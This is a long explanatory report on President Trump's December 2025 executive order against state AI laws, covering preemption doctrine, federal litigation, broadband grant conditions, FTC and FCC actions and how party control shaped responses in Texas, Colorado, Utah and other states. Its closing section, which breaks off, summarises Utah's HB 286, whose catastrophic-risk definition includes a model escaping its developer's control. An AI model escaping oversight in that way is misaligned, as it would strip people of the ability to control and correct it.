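# How party politics shaped state responses to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws

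## The order, its threats and what was done about them

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025 to curb state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). It instructs federal agencies to sue states over AI laws that the administration judges too burdensome and to cut some of those states' federal grants. It also calls for a national law to replace many state rules. Trump justified the order by saying that fifty separate sets of rules burden AI companies, especially start-ups, and handicap the United States in a race with its adversaries. Congress has passed no general AI law, so most American rules written for AI come from the states.

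In February 2026 the Washington news outlet Roll Call reported that a state's reaction to the order depended on its politics. Observers of state government commonly sort states by trifecta, meaning one party's control of the governorship and both legislative chambers, and one might expect Republican trifectas to go along with a Republican president and Democratic ones to defy him. A state run by either party can also hold back because it fears a lawsuit or needs federal money. How much party explains therefore depends on how real the order's threats were, which is partly a matter of law and partly of what the agencies did.

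### Why the order cannot void a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts also infer preemption where Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room, or where a state law conflicts with a federal one, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. A federal agency's rule can also displace state law if Congress gave the agency the power to make that rule.

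An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to tell the Attorney General which suits to bring, or to have a department review its grants. An order cannot by itself void a state statute, because a president has only the powers that the Constitution or Congress grants. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order.

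Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), stays within this limit and voids no state law. Sections 3 to 8 instruct federal officials, and section 9 confines those instructions to what "applicable law" allows. Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, who heads the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC campaigns against preemption, but lawyers who advise companies gave the same reading. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a note to businesses from the law firm ZwillGen, advised that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

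### Two refusals in Congress

Trump issued the order after Congress had twice failed to block state AI laws by statute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The Senate's version would have required states to leave AI unregulated if they wanted a share of new federal broadband grants. On 1 July the Senate, which had a Republican majority, removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin somewhat overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail. Late in the year Republican leaders in the House tried to revive preemption in the annual defence bill but could not get enough votes. Trump signed the order days later.

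Republican leaders thus backed preemption, but many Republicans disliked it before any state had to respond to it. The order also revived the link between AI laws and broadband grants that the Senate had rejected five months earlier.

### The task force and the subjects it may pursue

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department group whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo dated 9 January 2026, set up the group one day before the deadline. It names the Attorney General or a designee as chair and the Associate Attorney General as vice chair, and draws members from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and other senior offices. The memo repeats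 the order's grounds for a suit: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful".

The department is unlikely to win easily on any of these grounds. The interstate-commerce argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state business or burden trade between states far more than they benefit the public. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms that had to change were in other states. A state AI law that requires an out-of-state company to change its product looks much like that pork law. Agencies have written few regulations that bind AI developers,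 so there is little existing federal regulation for a state law to conflict with. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, reads the catch-all phrase "otherwise unlawful" as permission to use any other legal theory the department can come up with. A commentary in the National Law Review reported that legal experts expected the order to run into difficulty in court.

The Justice Department is known to have entered two cases over state AI laws, and in both, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had sued first. On 24 April 2026 the department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact produced by an automated system. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, but thought the order might well be behind the move.

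The other case came from Minnesota, and it bears on a common misreading of the order. Section 8 lists subjects on which the administration's proposed federal law should leave the states alone:

- child safety protections;
- AI computing and data-centre infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms;
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

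The order's child-safety exemption, in Section 8(b), only bars two White House advisers from proposing that Congress preempt state child-safety laws. Sections 3, 4 and 5, which cover lawsuits, the list of onerous laws and grants, contain no such exemption, so the order does not protect a state from being sued over a child-safety law. ZwillGen's note described the exemption more broadly, as covering "federal preemption efforts" in general.

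Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. On 18 August, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views on a case between other parties. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law during the case, but it argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law does. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, defends the ban as a measure against child and revenge pornography, as Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) reported. The ban protects adults as well as children, so it is not purely a child-safety law, and a statement of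 interest is a much milder step than a suit. Still, the department sided with xAI against a law that the state defends partly on child-safety grounds.

Neither Colorado nor Minnesota has a Republican governor, which fits the idea that the legal threat fell on the president's opponents. But two cases are weak evidence, and xAI chose both targets. The litigation also had not produced a precedent for other states to fear. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as a question to watch whether the task force would obtain any court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

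A newer Justice Department group has a confusingly similar name. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported its creation in November 2026. Its job is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, not to sue states over their laws.

### The list of onerous laws

Most of the order's remaining provisions depend on a Commerce Department evaluation of state AI laws. Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish it. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws, the order's word for those that conflict with its policy of minimal regulation. At a minimum, these had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The Secretary also had to identify laws for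 the task force to consider. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* observed that the order itself names only one state law, Colorado's.

Commerce did not publish its list by the 11 March deadline. In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of three steps due that day: the Commerce evaluation, the conditions on broadband money, and a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Commerce did not answer the outlet's questions. After the federal government's move against Colorado on 24 April, Jenner & Block also wrote that Commerce had "yet to publicly release such a list".

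Some websites nonetheless record the list as published. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* dates it to 11 March and names Colorado's AI Act and California's law on frontier models (the largest and most capable AI models) among the laws on it. The same site's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* also dates the FTC's statement to 11 March. That second date is certainly wrong, because the FTC first proposed its statement on 1 July. The site most likely reported deadlines as publication dates.

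Official statements support Axios's account of the neighbouring steps. The Commerce agency in charge of broadband grants announced on 6 March that its guidance would be late, and the FTC's proposal is dated July. The Commerce list did not appear on 11 March, and it had probably still not appeared by the end of November. Direct evidence about the list ends in late April, and the later evidence is indirect but consistent. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year, published on 29 November, listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, and did not include a Commerce list.

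For state legislators, the timing mattered more than the eventual outcome. Most legislatures do the bulk of their work between January and early summer. Throughout the spring of 2026, lawmakers with AI bills had nowhere to check whether the administration would call them onerous, and had to guess from the order's single example and what the White House disclosed. Axios described White House calls to state legislators as an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach" used in place of a federal policy. The White House also sent a memo opposing a bill in Utah, a Republican-led state. States that retreated in those months were therefore reacting to the prospect of a penalty or to direct contact from the White House, not to a penalty an agency had imposed.

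### The broadband money

The order's most concrete threat was to money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal grant program Congress created in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it. Trump's officials changed its rules to favour the cheapest technology over fibre-optic cable, and roughly $21 billion remained after the states drew up their plans. Under Section 5, the Commerce Department was to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", the part of the remainder that states could spend on things other than building networks. The uses under discussion include digital literacy classes, devices and help with bills.

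The threat to BEAD funding was limited from the start. It did not cover money for construction, the program's main purpose, and it depended on a list that Commerce had not published. Its legal authority was also doubtful, because Congress sets the conditions on federal grants and included none about AI laws in BEAD. The order's drafters seem to have recognized this problem, since they made states ineligible only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

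The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, was to publish its terms by 11 March. On 6 March, Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding, State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the agency had postponed its guidance on both how states could spend the $21 billion and which states might not get their share. NTIA head Arielle Roth said the agency needed more time to review comments. At the end of June, she promised a House subcommittee the guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

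On 3 September NTIA opened part of the money to another round of construction, for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and left the rest to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, 2026, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*). Roll Call's account of the new round mentions no condition about AI laws. The next day the agency told reporters that more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). On 30 September states were still waiting, and six senators from both parties had written to demand an answer (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). By 12 November states had their lists of eligible addresses for the construction round and about three months to settle disputes over them (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*).

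No state is known to have lost money over an AI law. By late August, NTIA had approved every state's final construction plans, including those of California and Illinois, two Democratic-led states with their own AI laws, though both still needed a technical sign-off from another Commerce agency. The approvals show that the administration did not extend its threat to these larger grants, but not that the threat was empty, because it had never covered construction money.

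The delay also weakened the threat as an incentive. At the end of September, a state that had given up an AI bill to protect its non-deployment funds was no closer to receiving them than California was. Republican-led states were waiting too. Deb Fischer of Nebraska and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, had signed a letter in March pressing NTIA to put the leftover money to use, and Bill Cassidy, Republican of Louisiana, joined the September letter. If fear of losing BEAD money influenced legislators, it was because the sum was large and the rules were unknown, and both parties' states faced that uncertainty.

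A broader provision in Section 5, which drew less attention, told every federal agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it could make them conditional on a state having no conflicting AI law. A state with such a law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant. In effect, the provision offers states money not to enforce their AI laws, and it could affect grants far beyond broadband. The order gave agencies no deadline for carrying it out.

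### Preemption through the FTC and the FCC

An agency can displace state law if Congress has given it the authority, and the order attempts this twice. Section 7 gave the chairman of the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, until 11 March to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". On 1 July, nearly four months late, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to propose a statement. The vote came hours before a holiday weekend, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026).

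Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) sets out the first part of the FTC's theory. Users expect an AI system to pursue the goals they set for it, so a company that secretly steers it towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, deceives them, and section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that such steering may be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with a state law. A state law that compels the steering would then conflict with federal law and give way to the extent of the conflict. The FTC's example is Colorado's AI Act.

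The weakest part of the case for preemption is the claim that obeying a state's anti-discrimination rules means deceiving people. EPIC (2026) told the FTC that the agency had not shown how compliance would be deceptive and that it lacks the authority to preempt state laws anyway. The FTC itself acknowledges that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. If disclosure is enough, a company can often obey both the state and the FTC, which leaves little conflict for preemption to resolve. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also objected on constitutional grounds that the proposal would make a federal agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, which the group regards as a restraint on speech (EFF, 2026).

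Colorado had already repealed and replaced the law that was the main example in the FTC's proposed policy statement, which *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) covered. The FTC describes the act in its text as "recently revised". In late November the statement was still a proposal, and even a final version would not bind a court. A policy statement records how an agency reads the law, and since 2024 federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. In practice, a company or a Justice Department lawyer could cite the statement to support a court challenge to a state law.

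Section 6 gives a similar job to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. Its chairman must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. In principle, this is the tool best suited to preempting the transparency laws that some states have written for frontier models. But the 90 days allowed for opening the proceeding start only when Commerce publishes its list, so the FCC has no deadline until then. It is also doubtful that Congress ever gave a telecommunications regulator power over AI developers.

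### The search for a federal statute

Only Congress could give the administration everything it wanted, so under section 8 of the order two White House advisers were to recommend a law that would preempt conflicting state laws outside the exempted subjects. The White House published its four-page framework on 20 March 2026, repeating the order's call for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios judged it closer to a list of priorities than a detailed plan, and doubted that Republicans in Congress could fit all of it into one bill that Democrats would also support.

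The first serious bipartisan text was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which would have lasted ten years. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models" and that, in exchange, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Under that wording, states could still regulate many uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

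Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Broadband Breakfast described in November as the leading bill. Its preemption clause would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reporting. It would leave in place generally applicable laws, protections for minors, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, and rules for a state's own purchasing.

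On 19 November Trahan published a revised explanation of the bill that would reverse much of its effect on the states. It calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state rules but leaving stricter ones in place. The order, by contrast, seeks to remove the strictest state laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so the version that protects stricter states has better prospects there. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as "more protective", which Broadband Breakfast lists among the open questions.

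## What people in the states said in the first ten weeks

Most of the state politicians quoted in the press in the days after the signing said they would keep legislating. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator behind California's law on frontier models, promised that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court", according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor of the Colorado law named in the order, called the order "just a bunch of hot air" in Stateline's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025).

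Republicans objected too. Florida governor Ron DeSantis, who had just proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" for the state, wrote on social media that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", according to the government-relations firm MultiState (2025). Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative in South Carolina, told Stateline that he agreed with "not overregulating" but that Washington had no right to stop him from protecting his constituents. He planned to introduce a chatbot bill in January. Stateline found AI consumer-protection proposals in six Republican-led states: Missouri, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Texas and Utah. In Georgia, where Republicans controlled the General Assembly, a state Senate committee had recommended AI laws to protect children shortly before Trump issued the order, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC's *Trump wants states to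 back down on AI laws* (2025).

Democrats and Republicans objected in different ways. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the order a "con", and state officials considered a lawsuit. According to Governing's *States Plan to Continue Regulating AI, Despite Trump's Order* (2025), DeSantis argued that Florida's proposals would be "very consistent" with the order even on a broad reading, but added that the state had a right to pass them regardless. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said on TikTok that he supported a national framework but that it should come through Congress. None of the Republicans in these reports threatened to sue. They mostly shared the president's aim of light regulation and disputed his method, which left them more room to compromise later.

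Democrats did not all agree either. In May 2025, a spokesperson for Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, said Polis supported the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was then considering.

These early statements are weak evidence of what states would do. Reporters spoke mainly to politicians who had sponsored AI bills, and a sponsor risks little by promising in December to keep going. The order's defenders in the same coverage were trade associations and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school. Frazier argued that one state's rules on training AI models effectively bind the whole country, because companies cannot afford to tailor a model to each state. The stories did not include state officials who preferred to leave AI to Washington, such as Danny Perez, the Republican speaker of Florida's House. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a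 digital-rights group, expected legislators to keep working on AI, but had "no doubt" that the order was meant to chill regulation.

### Whom Roll Call interviewed

On 19 February 2026, ten weeks after the signing, Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* reported that the order's effect on future legislation "depends on a state's politics". More cautiously, the article suggested that lawmakers aligned with the administration "may be more likely" to take threats of lawsuits or lost funding seriously. That describes how lawmakers might view the threats, not how they would respond. Roll Call also listed Texas, then under full Republican control, with Colorado and California among the states where supporters of AI regulation meant to go ahead.

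The outlet spoke to five people, none of whom held public office. Four worked for advocacy groups or think tanks:

- Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, a national organisation;
- Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit;
- David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative non-profit;
- Kevin Welch, president of the Texas digital-rights group EFF-Austin.

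The fifth was Loren Furman, chief executive of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Fiefia was the only state legislator quoted, and the quote came from the December TikTok post.

Venzke thought the order rested on "faulty legal theories" and would mostly fail to stop states from regulating AI. Venzke also questioned whether the administration could attach new conditions to BEAD money. That reasoning applies equally to Republican-led and Democratic-led states, so party should have made little difference if legislators were guided by legal advice alone.

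Furman gave the best evidence that it did. She represented industry in a working group that was renegotiating Colorado's AI Act, and she had not seen "a lot of attention paid" to the order. She said this was because Democrats held the majority and expected to make the decisions themselves. She expected at least two more AI bills that session. If the federal government sued, she thought the state's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, would fight, since he had been "filing lawsuits almost daily" against the administration. Businesses in those talks stood to gain if Democrats feared the order, so Furman had some reason to play up its influence, but she played it down. However, she was describing the mood in February, before the Justice Department joined xAI's suit and Colorado replaced the law.

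Olle, whose group had co-sponsored California's SB 53, called the order a "harassment scheme". She knew of no worry in California about losing BEAD money or other grants, even though the state was then working on its budget. She said the bigger obstacle to new AI laws there was the technology industry, whose executives and allies had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees to defeat candidates. In December, Governing had reported that a committee backed by an AI company was working against Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's Assembly who had co-sponsored a bill on powerful AI models. A Democratic-led state could therefore hold back on AI laws for reasons unrelated to the president.

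Roll Call had much less evidence from Republican-led states. It cited Fiefia's post, the White House memo against Fiefia's bill (HB 286), and the two Texans. It named no legislature that had withdrawn a bill because of the order, and it reported that AI bills were advancing in Republican-led Florida and Utah as well as in Democratic-led Washington and Virginia. The idea that the president's allies were holding back depended largely on what Dunmoyer said about Texas.

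### Texas and its 2025 law

The Texas Legislature had already passed a broad AI law, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), or HB 149. It took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order. The bill had eight Republican and four Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025).

Much of HB 149 depends on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class, such as people of a particular race, sex or religion. Disparate impact, when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others, is "not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent. So a company whose hiring software rejects more applicants of one race does not break this law unless the state can show that it meant to discriminate.

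The act also bans AI systems meant to encourage suicide, violence or crime, systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes, and chatbots designed to hold sexual conversations while posing as a child. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified treatment or violate their rights. State and local agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and health-care providers must tell patients when they use AI in their treatment.

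Enforcement is mild. Individuals cannot sue under the act. The attorney general, who has almost exclusive power to enforce it, must first give a violator 60 days to fix the problem, and cannot sue if the violator does so and documents it. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, plus daily fines if the violation continues. A company can defend itself by showing that it found the problem through its own testing. The act also overrides every local AI rule in Texas, as Trump wants Congress to do with state AI laws.

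All this is consistent with the order's stated policy. In the order, Trump criticizes Colorado's law for counting disparate impact as discrimination, which he says pushes companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. Texas took the opposite position, so a developer there has no legal reason to adjust a model's outputs merely to even out results between groups. The main duty to disclose AI use falls on government. Dunmoyer told Roll Call that Texas punishes "demonstrable harm" done with bad intent and mostly avoids making companies "check these boxes before you operate".

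The legislature finished HB 149 in May 2025, more than six months before Trump signed the order, so the order did not produce this resemblance. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican representative who sponsored the act, had started closer to Colorado's approach. *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, his 2024 draft, opened its definitions with "algorithmic discrimination", the idea at the centre of Colorado's law. The legislature adopted an intent test instead. Party can therefore matter before any threat arrives, because it shapes the kind of law a state writes and so how much the state has to fear from a Republican administration.

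Representative Capriglione was not worried, telling Bloomberg Government that "the legislation we passed is well within the intent of the White House's framework" (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026). The interview appeared on 11 March, nine days before the White House published its legislative framework, so he was judging by the order and the administration's general position. He thought Republican and Democratic states differed mainly in whether they regulated what AI "could theoretically do" or the specific uses they wanted to prevent.

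That confidence was reasonable as a political forecast, but Texas had less legal protection than some Texans believed. Dunmoyer and Welch both pointed out that parts of HB 149 match the exempted subjects, such as child safety and a state's own use of AI. But those exemptions do not cover lawsuits or grants. Not everyone considered HB 149 a light-touch law, either. *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*, from the think tank Texas Policy Research, used a national study of state AI laws to reopen the debate over the act. Texas was protected because the administration had little reason to attack a law so close to its own policy.

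### The broadband money and the decision to wait

Texas lawmakers from both parties opposed the order in December, as Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump's order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported. By February, Dunmoyer was describing "a lot of disappointment" and a sense that Washington was punishing states for taking the lead. But lawmakers were also telling Dunmoyer, more cautiously, "let's pause and wait and see what happens with the executive order".

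Dunmoyer linked this caution partly to broadband funding. Roll Call reported that Texas had $1.27 billion in approved BEAD deployment funds, and Dunmoyer said that having to choose between the AI law and connecting rural communities would be "a tremendously hard political decision".

The order did not threaten deployment funds, so it did not pose that choice. Texas's total award was $3.3 billion, according to FOX 4's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). That leaves about $2 billion beyond the approved construction plans, and the money at risk was within that remainder. Texas may have had more to lose than the $1.27 billion figure suggests, but the loss would not have cancelled the rural connections already approved. Legislators who believed those connections were at risk would still have felt pressure.

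Firmer evidence that federal money mattered to Texas Republicans predates the order. Republican Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June 2025, while Congress was still considering the moratorium on state AI laws. In a message attached to his signature, he directed state agencies to "take action necessary to ensure federal funding will not be compromised" if federal law ended up prohibiting states from enforcing AI rules. The Senate removed the moratorium nine days later, so that condition was never met, and an executive order does not meet it either. Even so, Abbott had stated in writing that Texas would put federal funds ahead of its AI law if Congress forced it to choose.

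Welch doubted that the administration would force it. Welch said Trump's officials used funding threats in a partisan way and were "far more likely" to direct them at "what they perceive as blue states". They would probably "have a dialogue" with Texas. The record so far mostly supports this. The Justice Department has entered cases against AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota, while the White House sent Republican-led Utah a memo. But the memo left little room for dialogue, because in it the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable".

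Welch's point also complicates Roll Call's suggestion that the president's allies would take the order's threats more seriously. If penalties fall mainly on Democratic-led states, Republican legislators had less to fear from the order. Both claims can be true if Republicans held back for reasons other than fear, such as loyalty to Trump, agreement with the policy, or a wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

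Dunmoyer gave a second-hand account of the pause, without naming any lawmaker or bill. Texas lawmakers also gave up nothing by waiting, because the Legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years and so had no 2026 session in which to pass or abandon an AI bill. A Texas Republican who intended to drop the subject would have looked the same as one who intended to return to it in January 2027.

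### What Texas has done since

A pause could have shown up in the enforcement of HB 149, which was in force throughout 2026. The consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen urged Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, to apply Texas's AI laws despite the order and to investigate Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. It complained that Abbott and Paxton had "expressed no such outrage" over a company owned by an ally of the president. If the complaint is fair, their silence about Grok could reflect Musk's standing with Republicans as easily as the order.

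Texas Republicans did talk about AI. After the White House released its framework in March, state lawmakers voiced concerns about AI's expansion (Texas Scorecard, *Texas Lawmakers Respond to Trump's Proposed National AI Framework*). In June Abbott recommended that the legislature regulate data centres, which Martinez (2026), in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*, described as a "striking call for industry regulation" in a state proud of its friendliness to business. By August Abbott had imposed a moratorium on data centres. Critics said that only legislation would be enough and demanded a special session (Weber 2026, *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session*). Later that month Paxton, by then running for the US Senate, promised to ban chatbots that endanger children (Habashy 2026, *Ken Paxton releases data center platform*).

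Trump's proposal for a federal law exempts data centres and child safety, so these Republicans could call for regulation in these areas without openly contradicting it. They were also campaigning in an election year, and local anger over water and electricity is enough to explain the moves on data centres.

In November 2026, Abbott and every other Republican candidate for statewide office in Texas lost, according to *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance* (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026). Democrats will also control the state House in 2027, while Republicans keep the Senate, according to *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature* (Cobler, 2026). Republicans will therefore lose their trifecta in January, and any AI bill will need votes from both parties to pass.

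Dunmoyer had said in February that Texas's willingness to fight a federal lawsuit could depend on who became attorney general. The Democrat Nathan Johnson won that race in an upset (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*). Johnson has said the office will sue the Trump administration when it oversteps in Texas (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026, *In Major Upset, Nathan Johnson Takes Texas Attorney General's Office for Democrats*). The defeated Republican, Mayes Middleton, had promised to "use every resource and tool to back up the president". Johnson did not mention AI, but his promise makes Texas more likely to defend HB 149 if the Justice Department challenges it. He will also take over the power to enforce the act.

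Texas lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills for the 2027 session on 9 November, the first day of filing, according to Ardary (2026), in *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*. One of the early AI proposals, House Bill 914 from the Democratic representative Suleman Lalani, builds directly on HB 149. It would require businesses as well as government agencies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, and would take effect on 1 September 2027, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. The bill would extend the Texas law from the state's own use of AI to disclosures by private companies, one of the areas in which the order tells the Commerce Department to look for onerous laws. Democrats also campaigned on reining in data centres and now have to decide how, according to KWBU's *Texas Democrats promised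 to rein in data centers* (2026).

The election has made Dunmoyer's report almost impossible to test. If Texas passes strong AI laws in 2027, it could be because Republicans stopped waiting or because Democrats won the House. A bill filed by a Democrat after the election is not evidence of what Republican lawmakers would have done if they had kept control.

### From motives to outcomes

The February interviews are most useful for understanding motives and expectations, which rarely appear in a bill's official history. Furman was in the Colorado negotiations and could report what the participants cared about. Dunmoyer talked to Texas lawmakers and could report that they felt disappointed, worried about broadband and wanted to wait.

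Interviews are much worse at showing whether the order changed an outcome, because nobody interviewed could know what a legislature would have done without it. People also have reasons to misstate the order's influence. A sponsor whose bill failed may prefer to blame the White House, and a leader who disliked the bill from the start may use the president's objection as an excuse.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a more testable claim to Bloomberg Government in March. He said that Republican legislators still believed in their AI bills, but that people at a "choke point", such as a governor or a House speaker, "get cowed and intimidated". Checking this requires finding a bill that had support, a leader who stopped it, and evidence of when and how the White House intervened. Utah and Florida held legislative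 sessions in which this could have happened, but Texas did not.

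## Utah and Florida: Republican-led states where major AI bills stopped

Utah provides a test of Carson's claim. A Republican there wrote an AI bill, a House committee approved it with no votes against it, the White House objected in writing, and Republican leaders let the bill die. In Florida, the Republican governor wanted an AI law and the Senate passed a bill twice, but the Republican speaker of the House never took it up. Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers in each state, so Democrats could not have stopped either bill on their own.

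### What Utah's HB 286 required

Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, used to manage a Google team that helped other companies adopt one of its early AI models. He came away believing that large technology companies cared mainly about profit, according to Riccardi's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). He presented the bill as a response to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Raine's family is suing OpenAI and says that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Fiefia told a House committee that OpenAI, trying to keep up with a competitor, had rushed out the version Raine used, the Standard-Examiner reported.

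The committee approved a revised text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). It defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the largest training runs reach. Most duties applied to "large frontier developers", companies that had trained such a model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million.

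The bill required each large developer to publish a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. It defined these as foreseeable risks that a model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do so by helping someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. In the plan, the developer had to explain how it tested for these risks, what it did about them, how it used outside assessors and how it protected unreleased models from theft.

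A large developer also needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. The plan had to address the risk that the chatbot would behave towards a child in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, death or severe emotional distress if a person did it.

The bill would have required the developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new model. The developer would have had to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident put lives at immediate risk. Every three months, it would also have had to send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. Fines would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for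 each later one, and only the state's attorney general could have sued for them. The bill would also have protected employees who reported safety concerns.

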